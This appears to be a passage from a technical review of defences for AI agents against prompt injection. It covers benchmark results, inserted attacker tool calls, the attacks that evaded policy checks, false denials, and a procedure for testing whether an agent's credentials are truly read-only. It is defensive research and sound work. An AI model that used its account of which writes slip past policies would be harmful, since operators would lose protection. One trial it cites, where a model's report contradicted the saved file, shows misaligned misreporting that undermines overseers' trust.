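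Such defences have less room to improve results on AgentDojo when the models are newer. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of two 2026 models on 20 banking cases per condition. Neither model carried out the attacker's goal, with or without an authorisation gateway, although the gateway did block seven calls that the attack had prompted. The gateway also reduced utility without an attack from 100% to 80%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

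Testers can make the attack attempt themselves when the model rarely does. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) used this method to test a system that checks each call against the agent's permissions, its earlier actions and the session's declared purpose. The test program inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call, for 609 combinations of user task and attack, using Claude Haiku 4.5.

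| Test | Who chose the attack call | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | The model | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, Claude Sonnet 4 | The model | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| aiAuthZ, two 2026 models | The model | 0% | 0% |
| Muruaga, deletions | The test program | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Muruaga, other harmful changes | The test program | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Muruaga's rates are higher partly because the test gives the model no chance to resist, so they don't show that the defence is worse than Progent. When Muruaga ran both systems with the same model and let it choose its own calls, no attacks succeeded against either. Even without a defence, some inserted calls failed because the attack needed information the agent hadn't yet read.

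Eighteen of the 609 inserted attacks got past the defence. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of write as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. In the other four, the policy had no rule against reading a file and then deleting it. A rule against all writes would have blocked all 18, but it would also have stopped the agent from creating the events that users asked for.

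### What reviewers look for besides security

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, lists three causes of what it calls *excessive agency*. Excessive functionality means the agent has tools it doesn't need. Excessive permissions means its tools can do more in the systems they connect to than the task requires. Excessive autonomy means the agent can take consequential actions without anyone's approval.

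A read-only command list reduces an agent's functionality, a read-only token reduces its permissions, and an approval prompt reduces its autonomy. PocketOS had problems in all three areas because its agent could send any web request, the token could delete production data, and Railway didn't require confirmation. OWASP also advises developers to have the downstream system authorise each action instead of leaving that decision to the model. For a read-only agent, that means using a credential that only allows reads.

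A system that refuses every request would get a perfect score for blocking attacks, so Surapani and colleagues propose that reviewers also measure false denials, the burden on users, delay, compatibility with existing IAM systems, and whether the audit trail survives. Researchers have started to measure some of these.

False denials reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Muruaga's system completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks when a simulated person could approve the actions it held back, and 13.9 points fewer when it refused them. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose a more specific measure, the share of tasks that fail because the agent never received a tool it legitimately needed. For a read-only agent, it makes sense to count only tasks that can be done by reading, since a refused write is the intended result.

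The burden on users depends on how many approvals the system requests and whether people can judge them. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates needed approval. Parkinson and colleagues, in their proposal for temporary permissions, cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but the high rate also fits Qovery's warning about decision fatigue.

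The check itself can be very fast. Muruaga's took at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99% of cases, excluding the model and the network. A restriction can add or save far more time by changing how the agent behaves. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) reports that a shorter list of permitted tools added 36 seconds to a run and lowered task success by 10%. A policy check shortened runs by about three and a half minutes because the agent explored less, while a content filter added almost 54 minutes because the agent kept retrying.

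A read-only role is easier to fit into existing systems, because the provider's IAM system already enforces it. A separate policy language can express finer rules, but someone has to keep them consistent with the underlying roles. For auditing, existing systems often identify the agent but not the person it works for. Surapani and colleagues find this gap in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where each call can be traced to the agent's role but carries no record of the user who requested the task.

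### A check on a disposable resource

Benchmark scores can't tell an operator whether a particular agent's token permits writes. The operator can find out by testing a resource that nobody needs, such as an empty storage bucket:

1. Create the resource under the same access policies as the systems that need protection.
2. Change a harmless label on it with an administrator's credential, to confirm that the write works.
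3. List every credential available in the agent's environment, including saved logins and inherited variables.
4. From that environment, under the agent's user account and on its network, request the same change with each credential. Try it through the restricted command and also as a raw API call.
5. Record the response and which enforcement point produced it, using the service's log to confirm whether the request arrived.
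6. Inspect the resource itself, then delete it with the administrator's credential.

The operator should send these requests from a script instead of asking the agent to send them. The agent may decline, in which case the test would measure q again. Its report may also be wrong. In one of Hossain and Mahmud's trials, the model's account contradicted the saved file.

The results for one credential can be read as follows:

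| Restricted command | Raw API call | What the operator has learned |
|---|---|---|
| The program refuses | Not tried | The command list works, but the token is untested |
| The program refuses | The service makes the change | The token can write, so only the command list blocks this change |
| The program refuses | The service denies permission | The token can't make this change |
| The program refuses | The network blocks the request | The agent can't use this route, but the token is untested |
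| The program refuses | The service reports an invalid request or an expired token | The test failed and needs repeating |
| The service makes the change | The service makes the change | Neither restriction works for this change |

A refusal by the command-line program alone doesn't show whether the token is read-only, because the program stops before it sends anything to the service. It would refuse in the same way with an administrator's token. The raw API call tests whether the service restricts the token itself.

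If the network blocks that call, the operator can repeat it from a trusted machine outside the agent's network to find out what the token permits. Likewise, the agent's request to a credential broker shows only whether the broker refuses the write, so the operator can test the broker's token directly to find out what would happen if the broker's rules failed.

### What the check can miss

The check covers only the combinations of path and credential that the operator tried. With three known credentials and two paths, there are six tests. If the agent later finds a fourth credential in an old project folder, none of the six results applies to it. The guarantees of Parkinson and colleagues' design don't cover credentials missing from the declared deployment, and any test of this kind has the same limit. Running the agent in a fresh container with one token makes it much easier to list every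 credential.

If a token is blocked from making one harmless write, that doesn't show that other writes are blocked. A token that can't change a label might still be able to delete the bucket or change who has access to it. The operator can test one operation from each category of permission, then read the role's policy to check the rest. The test resource also needs a copy of any resource policy on the real one.

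Test results go out of date when the tools change. A new version of the command-line program may add a command that the list lets through, and a provider may give an existing tool new powers, as Google did with BigQuery's `execute_sql`. Surapani and colleagues call a mismatch between a tool's description and its behaviour *implementation drift*. They recommend recording each tool's version and a fingerprint of its description, and reviewing the policy whenever either changes. If the provider changes a tool's behaviour but not its description, the fingerprint stays the same, so the operator also needs to repeat the test writes from time to time.

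Permissions can also change after a test. An administrator may widen the agent's role to fix an urgent problem and forget to narrow it again, or a developer may log in on the agent's machine. An operator can run the check automatically every night and after each change to a role, tool or machine, with an alert if any test write succeeds. Between runs, the operator can search the service's log for successful writes under the agent's identity, but this will miss writes the agent made with somebody else's credential.
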